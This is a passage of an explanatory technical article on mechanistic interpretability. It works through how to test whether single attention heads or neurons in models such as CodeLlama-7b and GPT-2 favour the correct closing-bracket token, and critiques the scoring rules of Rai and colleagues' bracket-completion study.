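# Testing whether a transformer component reliably promotes the correct token over distractors

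## What the test asks, and the bracket task it was built on

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer produces text one piece, or token, at a time, and each token is determined by adding up contributions from thousands of small parts of the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. One of its simpler tests checks, over many prompts, whether a single part promotes the correct next token more than plausible wrong ones.

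In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) built a version of this test to find out why language models that can write working functions still get closing brackets wrong. In their version, a component must score the correct answer at least as high as every wrong candidate, and that score must reach a set share of the component's own highest score.

### How a transformer arrives at its next token

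The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, word fragments or runs of punctuation from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. From then on it keeps one running vector per token position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

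Attention heads do some of this adding. A head moves information between positions. For the last position in the prompt, it compares that position's vector with the vectors at all positions so far and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average what it extracts from those positions, then transforms the average and adds the result to the stream. Separate weight matrices control which tokens a head draws on and what it writes from them. Software usually stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to each head adding its own output independently, which is why researchers can study one head at a time.

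Feed-forward layers do the rest of the adding, and they work on each position separately. Each layer's output is a sum over its neurons. Each neuron has an output vector that is the same for every prompt, and it adds that vector multiplied by a coefficient that the layer computes from the current state of the stream.

From here on, a component means one attention head or one feed-forward neuron. Rai and colleagues count 1,024 heads and 131,072 neurons in CodeLlama-7b, a 32-layer model that Meta trained for programming. The neuron count is probably too low, because it implies 4,096 neurons per layer, yet their list of notable neurons includes number 9,695 of layer 27.

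After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A further function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities, but it preserves their order, so a model that always picks the most probable token picks the one with the highest logit. Write *e* for the original token vector, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ for the component outputs at the last position and *U* for the unembedding matrix. Leaving out constant terms:

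logits = (*e* + *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ)*U* = *eU* + *c*₁*U* + … + *c*ₙ*U*

The second step is ordinary algebra, and the whole test rests on it. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, describe it as moving the unembedding matrix inside the sum. The logit of any given token is then a sum of plain numbers, one from each component and one from the starting vector, and a researcher can read off how much a particular head added to the right answer and how much to a wrong one. (Real transformers also rescale the stream before the final multiplication, a step called layer normalisation that complicates the picture somewhat.)

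### A component is not a mechanism

A component in any layer can add to the final logits in this way, but what it adds depends on what it reads from the residual stream, which other components wrote there. The mechanism is the full chain of computation from prompt to answer, and the component under test is only its last step.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give a good idea of how much can lie behind that last step. Working at OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, which leaves few enough connections for a person to follow. In one task the model has to close a list with `]` if the list is flat and with `]]` if it is nested. The chain they traced runs as follows:

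1. Each opening bracket leaves a mark in the residual stream.
2. A head in layer 2 spreads its attention almost evenly over the whole context, so its output is the average of those marks over all the tokens so far. The size of that average serves as the model's measure of nesting depth.
3. A head in layer 4 acts as a threshold. When the average is high enough, it adds a vector that raises `]]`.

Testing only the layer-4 head would correctly show that it promotes `]]` on nested lists and not on flat ones, but it would not reveal that the model averages where it should count. Gao and colleagues traced the whole chain and correctly predicted two failures from it. A very long nested list diluted the average until the model wrongly wrote `]`, and stray opening brackets in a comment made it write `]]` after a flat list. The dilution failure also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability, so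 it isn't specific to the sparse ones, but these results don't show that a model as large as CodeLlama-7b handles brackets the same way.

A head can also attend to the right information and still promote the wrong token. Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, the forerunner of the study by Rai and colleagues, looked at two heads in CodeLlama-7b: head 0 in layer 30 (L30H0) and head 24 in layer 27 (L27H24). When the model has to close a line of nested function calls, both heads attend mainly to a function name whose bracket is still open, which suggests that they draw on the same information. L30H0 then promotes the correct number of closing brackets, but L27H24 promotes exactly two whatever the prompt requires, so it helps when the answer is two and hurts when the answer is three or four. This can happen because a head has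 separate weights for where it attends and what it writes. Miller and colleagues call it "incorrect knowledge association". Attention patterns are fairly weak evidence of what a head has computed, but the case shows that a test of the last step alone will fail L27H24 on the longer answers without revealing that the problem is in what the head writes.

Rai and colleagues give two reasons for studying only the last step. Tracing a full mechanism takes a lot of work even for simple tasks, and every internal computation has to influence the output through some component that adds to the final logits. If the prediction is wrong, the wrong numbers must appear somewhere in that sum. This is a sound reason to look there for the components that pushed towards the error, but it doesn't explain how those components came to do so. When Rai and colleagues describe a component that passes the test as the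 "prediction head" of a mechanism, they are inferring the rest of the mechanism.

### The bracket task

The task is to finish a line of Python by closing every bracket that is still open. A prompt whose answer is three closing brackets looks like this:

```
#print the string 454
print(str(str(454
```

The correct next token is `)))`. In all seven models that Rai and colleagues studied, runs of one, two, three and four closing brackets each have their own token, while longer runs take several. So the model makes a single choice among separate tokens, such as `))` and `)))`, instead of adding brackets until the line balances. A model could in principle write `))` first and add the missing bracket afterwards, but Rai and colleagues report that models that depart from the single-token form hardly ever balance the line.

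This gives four sub-tasks, one for each answer length. The prompts for the other three differ only in the number of nested calls to `str`, a Python function that turns a value into text. The prompt for one bracket has no calls, the prompt for two has one, and the prompt for four has three. For any prompt, the distractors (wrong answers that the tester names in advance) are the three bracket tokens of the wrong length.

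The comment on the first line fixes the number. Miller and colleagues found in early trials that without it, the line has too many reasonable continuations. After `print(str(1`, for example, a model might sensibly write another digit. With the comment, the only sensible continuation is to close the brackets.

For each sub-task, Rai and colleagues generated 350 training, 150 development and 150 test prompts by filling the template with random numbers from 100 to 999. They used the training prompts to score and rank components, not to retrain the model. They used the development prompts to choose a setting for later experiments that strengthen some of the components, and the test prompts to measure the outcome.

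Within a sub-task, the prompts are identical apart from a three-digit number that has no bearing on the brackets, so 350 of them are closer to repeated measurements of one situation than to 350 different situations. The variation that matters is in the four nesting depths. The templates also contain no closing brackets, so the correct number to add always equals the number of opening ones. The 168 prompts in the earlier study by Miller and colleagues were harder in this respect because they had between 2 and 12 opening brackets and could already include some closing ones, so a model had to compute the difference. On the newer prompts, a component could, in principle, promote the correct token using only the number of times `str` appears, or even the length of the line.

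The whole models score as follows on the newer task, according to Rai and colleagues:

| Model | Released | One bracket | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2019 | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2019 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 2019 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 2023 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
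| CodeLlama-7b | 2023 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 2023 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

GPT-2 is OpenAI's early family of language models. Meta developed CodeLlama from Llama 2, its general-purpose model. EleutherAI, a research group, made the openly released Pythia family for studies of this kind. All seven models are old and small by current standards (124 million to 7 billion parameters), so the figures illustrate the method but don't show what today's systems can do.

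GPT-2 XL scores 100% on one and two brackets but 0% on three and four, while CodeLlama-7b scores 99, 100, 98 and 87% on one to four brackets. A model that guessed blindly among the four bracket tokens would be right about a quarter of the time, so GPT-2 XL must consistently rank some other token above the correct one. Model size doesn't explain this failure, since the smaller GPT-2 Medium scores 93% on three brackets.

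The paper's text does not quite match its table. The text reports 100% accuracy for every model on one and two brackets, but the table shows CodeLlama-7b at 99% on one. The text also reports low accuracy for most models on both of the longer sub-tasks, but five of the seven reach at least 88% on three brackets, and the widespread collapse in accuracy comes at four. Which sub-task is harder also depends on the prompts. In the earlier study, CodeLlama-7b got all 28 of its four-bracket prompts right but only 76.2% of the three-bracket ones, and every failure was on a line with nine to eleven opening brackets.

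### Sound and faulty mechanisms

Rai and colleagues call a component a reliable contributor, and say it implements a "sound mechanism", if it selectively promotes the correct token with reasonable strength and across a general range of contexts. They call all other components unreliable contributors, which implement "faulty mechanisms".

By this definition, a sound mechanism must be selective, strong and general. The paper uses a looser standard to classify components. A component counts as implementing a sound mechanism if it beats the distractors on at least 70% of prompts in more than one sub-task. Two of the four sub-tasks are enough, and the strength of the promotion isn't considered. All other components are classed as faulty. The abstract describes faulty mechanisms as ones that introduce noise by promoting incorrect tokens, which fits L27H24 well. But "faulty" is a strong word for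 others in the category, which includes any head that is flawless on one sub-task and useless on the rest, and presumably a great many components that have nothing to do with brackets.

The paper's explanation of the errors relies on these labels. The hypothesis is that a model that gets the brackets wrong still has a sound mechanism, but faulty mechanisms overshadow it. This could happen because each logit is a sum of contributions from the model's components. Suppose a prompt needs three brackets, and (the numbers are invented) one good head adds 6 to `)))` and 4 to `))`, while five poor components each add 0.5 to `)))` and 1 to `))`. The totals are 8.5 for `)))` and 9 for `))`, so the model writes two brackets even though the largest single contribution favoured three.

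In CodeLlama-7b, the head L30H0 on its own scores the correct token above the distractors almost 100% of the time across the four sub-tasks, while the whole model averages 96%. This is evidence, at least for CodeLlama-7b, against the obvious rival explanation that the model never works out the right number, so no component has a correct answer to be outweighed. The comparison slightly favors the head, because it only has to rank four bracket tokens, while the model has to score the correct token above its entire vocabulary. CodeLlama-7b is also among the models that rarely fail. There are more errors for the hypothesis to explain in GPT-2 XL, where Rai and colleagues rely mainly on steering, multiplying the outputs of the better heads to see whether the errors go away.

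The explanation also rests on the assumption that components' contributions simply add together. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss other mechanisms, such as components that suppress noise from others.

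## Reading one component's output as scores over tokens

Finding how much one component adds to each logit on a given prompt takes four steps:

1. Run the prompt through the model and save what every component adds to the residual stream.
2. Pick out the vector that the component under test added at the last position. In GPT-2 XL this is a list of 1,600 numbers.
3. Multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token (50,257 of them in GPT-2 XL). Each column yields one score.
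4. Look up the scores of the correct token and the distractors.

The scores from step 3 are the component logits. Each is the dot product of the component's output and the token's column, so a token scores high when its column points in a similar direction to the output.

For an attention head, the output at the last position is

*c* = (*a*₁*x*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ)*VO*

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the vectors the head reads at each position, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are its attention weights, and *V* and *O* are the matrices that control what it extracts and what it writes. The component logits are *cU*. The attention weights are fixed once the run is over, so a researcher can also split a head's score for a token by position to see how much came from each part of the prompt.

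In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this split on prompts where a user's request conflicts with the system instruction that should override it. They look for heads in which the user's words add more to the predicted token than the system's words do, then scale the two contributions up and down. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of answers that obeyed the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%.

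For a feed-forward neuron, the output is *c* = *mv*, where *v* is the neuron's fixed output vector and *m* is its coefficient on this prompt. The neuron's component logits are therefore *m*(*vU*).

The readout has two names. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist multiplied GPT-2's whole residual stream by the unembedding matrix after each layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there, and called this the logit lens. Elhage and colleagues applied the same multiplication to the separate terms that make up the stream, a method researchers now usually call direct logit attribution. Rai and colleagues call their readout the logit lens, but it is closer to direct logit attribution because they apply it to single heads and neurons.

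### Reading a neuron from its weights

Because *v* is fixed, a researcher can compute *vU* without running the model. This ranks the whole vocabulary from the tokens the neuron can push up most to those it can push down most. Rai and colleagues take this reading from a 2022 paper by Mor Geva and colleagues.

The weights alone don't determine the coefficient. A positive coefficient preserves the ranking and a negative one reverses it. Earlier work looked mainly at the top of the ranking, and Rai and colleagues found that this misses half of what some neurons do. Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama-7b (L19N11) has `)))` and `))))` among its top 50 tokens and `)` among its bottom 10. On prompts that need four brackets, its coefficient averages 1.29, which raises the scores of the longer tokens. On prompts that need one bracket, it averages −1.04, so the neuron promotes `)`, an effect that the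 top tokens alone would not reveal.

Rai and colleagues write the coefficient as the output of one activation function, such as GELU or ReLU. Neither can produce −1.04, because ReLU is never negative and GELU never drops below about −0.17. The Llama models compute each coefficient as a product of two numbers, and that product can take any value, so the measurement is plausible even though the printed formula doesn't allow it. GPT-2 and Pythia do use GELU. A neuron in those models can still reverse its ranking of tokens, but its effect on the scores is then weak. A test that checks only the order of the tokens doesn't show how weak the effect is.

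The formula also implies that, barring ties, a neuron can favour the correct token on at most two of the four sub-tasks. Among the four bracket tokens, the one with the highest value in *vU* ranks first when the coefficient is positive, and the one with the lowest value ranks first when it is negative. Consistent with this limit, no neuron in any of the seven models reaches 70% accuracy on more than two sub-tasks.

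Heads don't have this limit, because a head's output can point in a different direction on every prompt, but they are harder to read from weights alone. Elhage and colleagues do this for very small models by multiplying a head's matrices by the token vectors on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other. Each entry in the resulting table gives the effect on one token's logit when the head attends to another token. In a deep model, the vector at an attended position already includes the output of many layers, so a table built from the original token vectors describes the head's effect less well.

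### The neuron filter

Rai and colleagues use the weight reading to shorten the list of neurons before running any prompts. They keep a neuron only if at least one of the four bracket tokens is among the top 50 or bottom 50 tokens in *vU*. Including the bottom 50 allows neurons that work through a negative coefficient to stay on the list.

The filter is a sensible way to save computation, but it can exclude accurate neurons. For example, it would remove a neuron that distinguishes `)))` well from the other three bracket tokens by ranking it 200th and the others much lower. The published counts of accurate neurons are therefore minimums.

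Passing the filter isn't strong evidence that a neuron has a role in the task either. CodeLlama-7b's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens. If the four bracket tokens fell at random places in each neuron's ranking, about 1 neuron in 80 would have one of them in the top or bottom 50, or roughly 1,600 of the 131,072 neurons that Rai and colleagues count. This is only a rough estimate, because the real rankings aren't random and the four tokens probably tend to move together. The accuracy scores on actual prompts are needed to separate useful neurons from those that pass by chance.

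### The final normalisation

The readout so far has skipped the rescaling that a transformer applies just before the unembedding matrix. In the standard version, layer normalisation, the model takes the final residual stream *x* and computes

((*x* − μ) / σ) × γ + β

LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries (μ), divides by their standard deviation (σ), multiplies each entry by its own learned number (the gain, γ) and adds a learned constant (β). The Llama models use a variant called RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average.

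Dividing by σ scales all of a component's scores by the same positive factor, so it preserves the order of the tokens and each score's ratio to the highest score. It therefore doesn't affect tests based on comparing scores, including both scoring rules in the bracket study.

The gain, by contrast, varies from one dimension to the next, so it can change which token a component favours. Suppose a model has only two dimensions and a component outputs (2, 1). The correct token's column in the unembedding matrix is (1, 0) and the distractor's is (0, 1.5). Without the gain, the correct token scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 and the distractor scores 2 × 0 + 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, so the component favours the correct token. With a gain of (0.5, 1), the output becomes (1, 1). The correct token then scores 1 and the distractor still scores 1.5, so the component favours the distractor.

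The ordering error is easy to fix by folding LayerNorm's gain into the unembedding matrix. Multiplying the component's output by that matrix then puts the tokens in the right order. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer et al., 2025) notes that the gain, bias and mean subtraction can all be folded into the neighbouring weights.

The algorithms printed by Rai and colleagues multiply the component's raw output by a matrix labelled as the unembedding matrix, without applying normalisation or gain. This is correct if the gain is already folded into the matrix, which common interpretability software can do when it loads a model. The algorithms don't specify whether it is, and if it isn't, the order of the bracket tokens could be wrong for some components. The steering results are somewhat reassuring because steering changes the component's output inside the running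 model, where the gain does apply. If the readout's ranking of the heads were badly wrong, strengthening the highest-ranked ones would be unlikely to fix the errors. This supports the ranking as a whole but doesn't confirm the rank of any single head.

### How far the readout is from the direct effect

Even with the gain in place, a component's score isn't exactly what the model would lose without it. Removing an output changes the residual stream, which changes σ, which rescales what every other component contributes. Write *r* for the final stream, *c* for the component's output, *s* for the scale with the component present and *s*′ for the scale without it. Leaving out constants and treating the gain as part of *U*:

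direct effect = *cU*/*s* + (*r* − *c*)*U* × (1/*s* − 1/*s*′)

The first term is the readout. The second is the contribution of everything else in the model, multiplied by the change in scale.

Baroni and colleagues measured how much the second term matters. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they subtracted the head's output from the final stream, recomputed the logit of the correct next token, and compared the change with the readout. Across 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the gap averaged 49% of the typical size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). When they trained a version of the model with a fixed number in place of σ, the gap fell to zero, as expected from the algebra.

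The 49% error is in the size of one token's score. The study did not measure how often the readout puts two tokens in the wrong order. The extra term widens or narrows whatever lead the rest of the model already gives one token over another, so it doesn't reflect which token the component itself promotes. The readout is arguably better for identifying that token, while the direct effect is better for predicting what happens if the component is removed.

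Some components act almost entirely through the normalisation scale. "Confidence neurons", which sit in the last feed-forward layer, have large output weights but affect all logits about equally, so their readout shows almost no preference between tokens. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activation of each of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with its average. This made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in the version without normalisation. These neurons seem to regulate the model's confidence, and a test for components that favour a token would miss them.

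Baroni and colleagues have released normalisation-free versions of all four GPT-2 models in the bracket study. Running the bracket test on these versions would remove the problem of scale, although they differ slightly from the originals and are more overconfident. Researchers still tend to accept the approximation. Zeng and colleagues, writing a year later, ignored layer normalisation when deriving their scores, and their intervention worked anyway.

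### Outputs that later components erase

The readout also assumes that whatever a component writes is still in the stream at the end. Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021 that this isn't always true. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, and they saw hints that some components free up space by reading what an earlier component wrote and adding its negative.

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a clear case of later heads removing an earlier head's output in a small four-layer model. They tracked how much of each component's output remained in the residual stream at later points. For head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2), the share stayed close to 100% through layer 1, then dropped to about 12% after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer were writing in the opposite direction. When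 they hid L0H2's output from those heads, about 91% of it survived, so the heads were responding to L0H2 and not cancelling it by coincidence.

The readout misjudges L0H2 because it scores the head as if nothing had changed its output. To show how misleading this can be, Janiak and colleagues wrote four prompts with obvious answers. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The readout attributes a sizeable share of the model's preference for "bottom" over "top" to L0H2. But when they fed the head 300 unrelated pieces of text in place of the prompt, its score hardly changed, so L0H2 favours "bottom" whatever the text is about. Four other heads that scored well on the same prompts had very different scores on the unrelated text, as expected of heads that use the prompt.

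This evidence comes from one head in one tiny model, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing on prompts with different correct answers and also using activation patching, which includes the effects that later components pass on. The bracket test follows the first recommendation. A head that always favours `)` will look perfect on prompts that need one bracket and fail on the other three sub-tasks.

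Several heads in the bracket study fit that description. In GPT-2 Large, one head in each of layers 1 to 6 reaches 70% accuracy on the one-bracket prompts and on no other sub-task. A head that always promotes `)` would produce this pattern, whether or not later layers erase its effect, and the scores don't rule that out. There are fewer later layers to erase the output of a head near the end of the model. Only one feed-forward layer and one full layer follow L30H0, the best head in CodeLlama-7b, whereas 17 full layers follow L30H16, the best head in GPT-2 XL.

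### Early layers and the output vocabulary

The unembedding matrix also may not usefully translate the outputs of early components. The logit lens works as well as it does because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the model's coordinates tend to stay similar from one layer to the next, though this isn't guaranteed.

Belrose and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), found that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo model families. In one GPT-Neo model, its output is not interpretable before layer 21. They attribute part of this failure to "representational drift", in which the model may represent the same feature differently at different layers.

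Their alternative, the tuned lens, uses a trained matrix and constant vector for each layer to convert the stream at that point into a form the unembedding matrix can decode. According to the documentation of the method's software, *Tuned Lens*, the training makes the resulting prediction match the model's final output as closely as possible. This compensates for any rotating, shifting or stretching between layers.

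Even for an early component, the plain readout gives the direct contribution to the final logits, apart from the scale. The stream carries the output of a head in layer 3 forward unchanged unless something cancels it, and the unembedding matrix then maps that output to logits. Drift makes it unclear whether this direct contribution matters. If later layers read the head's output in some other form, its scores over the vocabulary may be an unimportant side effect. The tuned lens instead measures what one could predict from the whole stream at a given layer, so applying it to a single head would partly credit that head with work that later layers usually do.

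In the bracket study, Rai and colleagues observe that the heads that do well on several sub-tasks tend to be in the deeper layers. The models may determine the number of brackets there, but some of the pattern could also come from the method. The readout can only detect an answer once a component writes it in terms of output tokens, so a head that passed on the nesting depth in some other form would score poorly at any layer. The depth-measuring head that Gao and colleagues found in layer 2 of their small model may well be such a case, because a later head turned its average into a preference for `]]`.

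## First criterion: the correct token must outscore the distractors

Rai and colleagues print their first scoring rule as a short algorithm. Its inputs are a component's output at the last position, the unembedding matrix, the correct token and the distractors. The steps are:

1. Multiply the output by the unembedding matrix to get the component logits.
2. Find the highest component logit among the distractors.
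3. If the correct token's logit is at least that high, return true.
4. Otherwise, return false.

The gap between the two logits is the margin:

margin = correct token's score − highest distractor's score

The rule returns true when the margin is zero or more, and component accuracy is the share of prompts for which it does. Rai and colleagues calculate it on the 350 training prompts of each sub-task, so each component has four accuracies, one per sub-task.

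Suppose that on the prompt ending `print(str(str(454`, which needs three brackets, a head produces these (invented) component logits:

| Token | `)` | `))` | `)))` | `))))` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The strongest distractor is `))))`, so the margin is 2.3 − 2.1 = 0.2 and the head passes. If it passes on 280 of the 350 prompts, its accuracy on this sub-task is 80%. On a prompt that needs two brackets, the same four scores would give a margin of 1.9 − 2.3 = −0.4, and the head would fail.

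### What the rule ignores

This criterion depends only on the sign of the margin. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves the margin at 0.2, so the head still passes. If the head adds 10 to every token in the vocabulary, the criterion is right to ignore the change, because the softmax output stays the same. But if it adds 10 to the four bracket tokens alone, it makes some closing bracket much more likely, and the criterion doesn't measure that effect. A head that subtracts 10 from the four bracket tokens also passes, even though it makes the model less likely to close the line at all.

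Multiplying a component's output by any positive number doesn't change the result either, so the rule can't distinguish a strong component from a very weak one. A head with a margin of 0.001 on every prompt has 100% accuracy. A head with a margin of 5 on 60% of prompts and −0.1 on the rest has 60% accuracy and misses the 70% threshold, although its average margin is about 3.

The rule also covers only tokens in the chosen set. The head in the example would still pass if it gave the word "banana" a score of 9. The second criterion is meant to catch such cases by comparing the correct token's score with the component's highest score.

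A component can pass without raising the correct token. If it gives `)))` a score of 0 and each distractor −3, its margin is 3. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap activations between prompts, similarly warns that any score based on a difference can rise because the right answer gained or because the wrong one lost. Both changes are equally useful for choosing among the four brackets, but only raising the correct token helps it outscore the rest of the vocabulary.

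Because the rule uses "at least", a component that outputs zero passes it, since every token scores 0 and the margin is 0. A component that did this on every prompt would have 100% accuracy on all four sub-tasks and count as implementing a sound mechanism. The paper's prose describes a stricter rule, in which the correct token must get the highest value of the four. The difference probably had little effect on the published results. GELU and the Llama models' activation function rarely produce an exact zero, and no neuron reached 70% on more than two sub-tasks, so the counts include no neuron that always outputs zero. In a model that uses ReLU, where exact zeros are common, a tester should replace "at least" with "more than".

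### How the distractors set the difficulty

With four candidates, chance accuracy is 25%. On any prompt, the component scores one of the four brackets highest, barring ties. If the top-scoring bracket doesn't depend on the nesting depth, the component's accuracies on the four sub-tasks add up to about 100%, so they average about 25%. With two candidates, the average is about 50%.

That average can come from a very uneven split, as when a head always favours the same token. High accuracy on a single sub-task is therefore weak evidence. Accuracy of at least 70% on each of two sub-tasks is much better evidence, because the total of at least 140% is too high for a component whose favourites are unrelated to depth. The output of a component that reaches 70% on both must depend on something that differs between the sub-tasks, but that could be the length of the line rather than depth.

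The same arithmetic makes the published head counts look surprisingly low. A head that scores the same candidate token highest on every prompt, whatever the depth, should pass one sub-task, so we might expect a large share of heads to pass at least one. In CodeLlama-7b, only 34 of 1,024 do. Perhaps most heads' top-scoring token changes with the three-digit number, which is plausible because the prompt ends with that number. Alternatively, the count may have used a condition missing from the printed algorithm. Rai and colleagues have released their code, so it should be possible to check this.

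An earlier study shows how much the chance level varies between tasks. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums*, gave models a few worked examples of a classification task and took each component's prediction to be the label word with its highest logit. They treated a whole feed-forward layer as one component. Their results for Llama-2-7B include:

| Task | Labels | Chance | Worst component | Best component | Whole model |
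|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 2 | 50% | 12.1% | 91.7% | 75.8% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 3 | 33.3% | 24.1% | 46.3% | 34.4% |
| AGNews (topic of a news story) | 4 | 25% | 3.0% | 80.8% | 70.0% |

An accuracy of 46.3% would be below chance on SST2, but on MNLI it is the best result of any component. The best figures are somewhat inflated because Chang and colleagues picked the best component on the same test examples they used to report its accuracy. Guessing among four balanced labels would be right about 25% of the time, so a component that is right only 3% of the time must carry information about the answer and push the output away from it.

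The choice of distractors matters as much as their number. Adding a distractor can never raise a component's accuracy. In the worked example, removing `))))` increases the margin from 0.2 to 0.4, and keeping `)` as the only distractor increases it to 2.7. If the distractors were unrelated words, any component that raised the scores of closing brackets in general would pass on every prompt, even if it did nothing to select the right number of brackets.

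By this standard, the bracket task has good distractors, because they are the same kind of token as the answer and differ from it only in the property under test. But the set may leave out serious rivals. Vocabularies often contain tokens that combine a closing bracket with other punctuation, such as `);`, and a component that favours one of these can still have perfect accuracy if the set omits it. A sensible precaution is to add the tokens that the whole model outputs when it gets a prompt wrong.

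### The logit difference

The best-known score of this kind uses a single distractor. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the distractor is "John". The score, called the logit difference, is the correct name's logit minus the distractor's.

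The model's logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other, but the average probability of the correct name was only 49%. The other name can't account for much of the remainder, so most of it must go to tokens outside the pair, which the logit difference doesn't measure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later audit of the same model on this task, reports 79.7% accuracy. A stricter comparison against the whole vocabulary would produce a drop like this, although the two studies may also differ in their prompts.

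*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, uses both logits and probabilities because they show different effects. Logits can show that a component lowers a particular answer's score, which may be invisible in the probabilities because the softmax squeezes low scores towards zero. Probabilities help to distinguish a change in the chosen tokens from a shift in logits across the whole vocabulary.

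A researcher can also take the logit difference of one component's output, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls direct logit difference attribution. With one distractor, this difference is the margin, and Rai and colleagues' rule only requires checking its sign.

Wang and colleagues also used the size of the logit difference. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with the one it made on a similar sentence with unrelated names, then measured the change in the average logit difference. Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Three of them favoured the correct name, mostly by attending to it and copying it. Two others attended to names in the same way but lowered the logits of those names, including the correct one. Component accuracy would distinguish the two groups but wouldn't measure how much each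 head raises or lowers the logit difference.

With a single distractor, the components' differences also add up to the model's own difference, apart from the complications of normalisation. Margins against several distractors don't, because the strongest distractor can vary from one component to the next. Suppose a prompt needs three brackets and two heads produce these scores:

| | `))` | `)))` | `))))` | Margin |
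|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Second head | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Both heads fail, but together they produce the right answer. Rai and colleagues describe components as making independent predictions, and component accuracy is consistent with that description, but it can't detect heads whose different errors cancel out.

### Comparing with the average, or adding everything up

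With several distractors, a tester can also subtract the average score of all the candidates instead of the highest distractor's score. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, on multiple-choice questions with the answers A, B, C and D. For each attention head and feed-forward layer, they subtracted the average score of the four letters from the correct letter's score, then averaged the result over 128 prompts. They found that 45 components accounted for 80% of the total positive effect.

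Lieberum and colleagues also considered subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary, but that version includes components that separate the four letters from all other tokens without favouring the correct one. They chose the four-letter average because they wanted to know how the model finds the correct answer, not how it determines that the answer should be a letter. They recommend using both in a full investigation.

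*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses both a yes-or-no test and a graded one. After swapping in a component's output from another prompt, it checks whether the correct option now has the highest logit of the four. It also measures how much that logit changed relative to the average of all four, so lowering the wrong options' logits raises the score.

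*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) scores each head by projecting its output onto the vocabulary, adding up its logits for A, B, C and D, and averaging the sum over questions that the model answered correctly. The sum doesn't depend on which letter is correct, so a high score shows that a head promotes answer letters, but not that it promotes the correct one over the other three.

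Three invented heads, on a question whose answer is A, show how far these scores can disagree:

| | A | B | C | D | Margin | A minus the average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −0.25 | 9 |
| Head 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Head 3 | 2 | 3 | −4 | −4 | −1 | 2.75 | −3 |

Head 1 has the highest sum, although it scores a wrong letter above the correct one. Head 2 clearly promotes the correct letter over the wrong ones, but its sum is zero. Head 3 gives two wrong letters low scores but still scores B above A, so it does well against the average but fails Rai and colleagues' rule.

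Lieberum and colleagues subtract the average of the four letters' scores, which leaves each letter's deviation from it. Epifantsev and colleagues use the sum, which is four times the average and so contains only the part that Lieberum and colleagues remove. The sum suits their purpose, which was to find the heads that make a model answer with a letter at all, but it would be a poor test of whether a head favours the correct answer.

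A head that raises every token's logit by 1 gains 4 points on this score, although this has no effect on the model's prediction. The printed formula also applies the final normalisation to each head's output separately, which removes most of the difference in strength between heads. The score therefore depends mainly on the direction of a head's output and is a poor measure of how much the head adds to the model's logits.

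### Comparing positions instead of tokens

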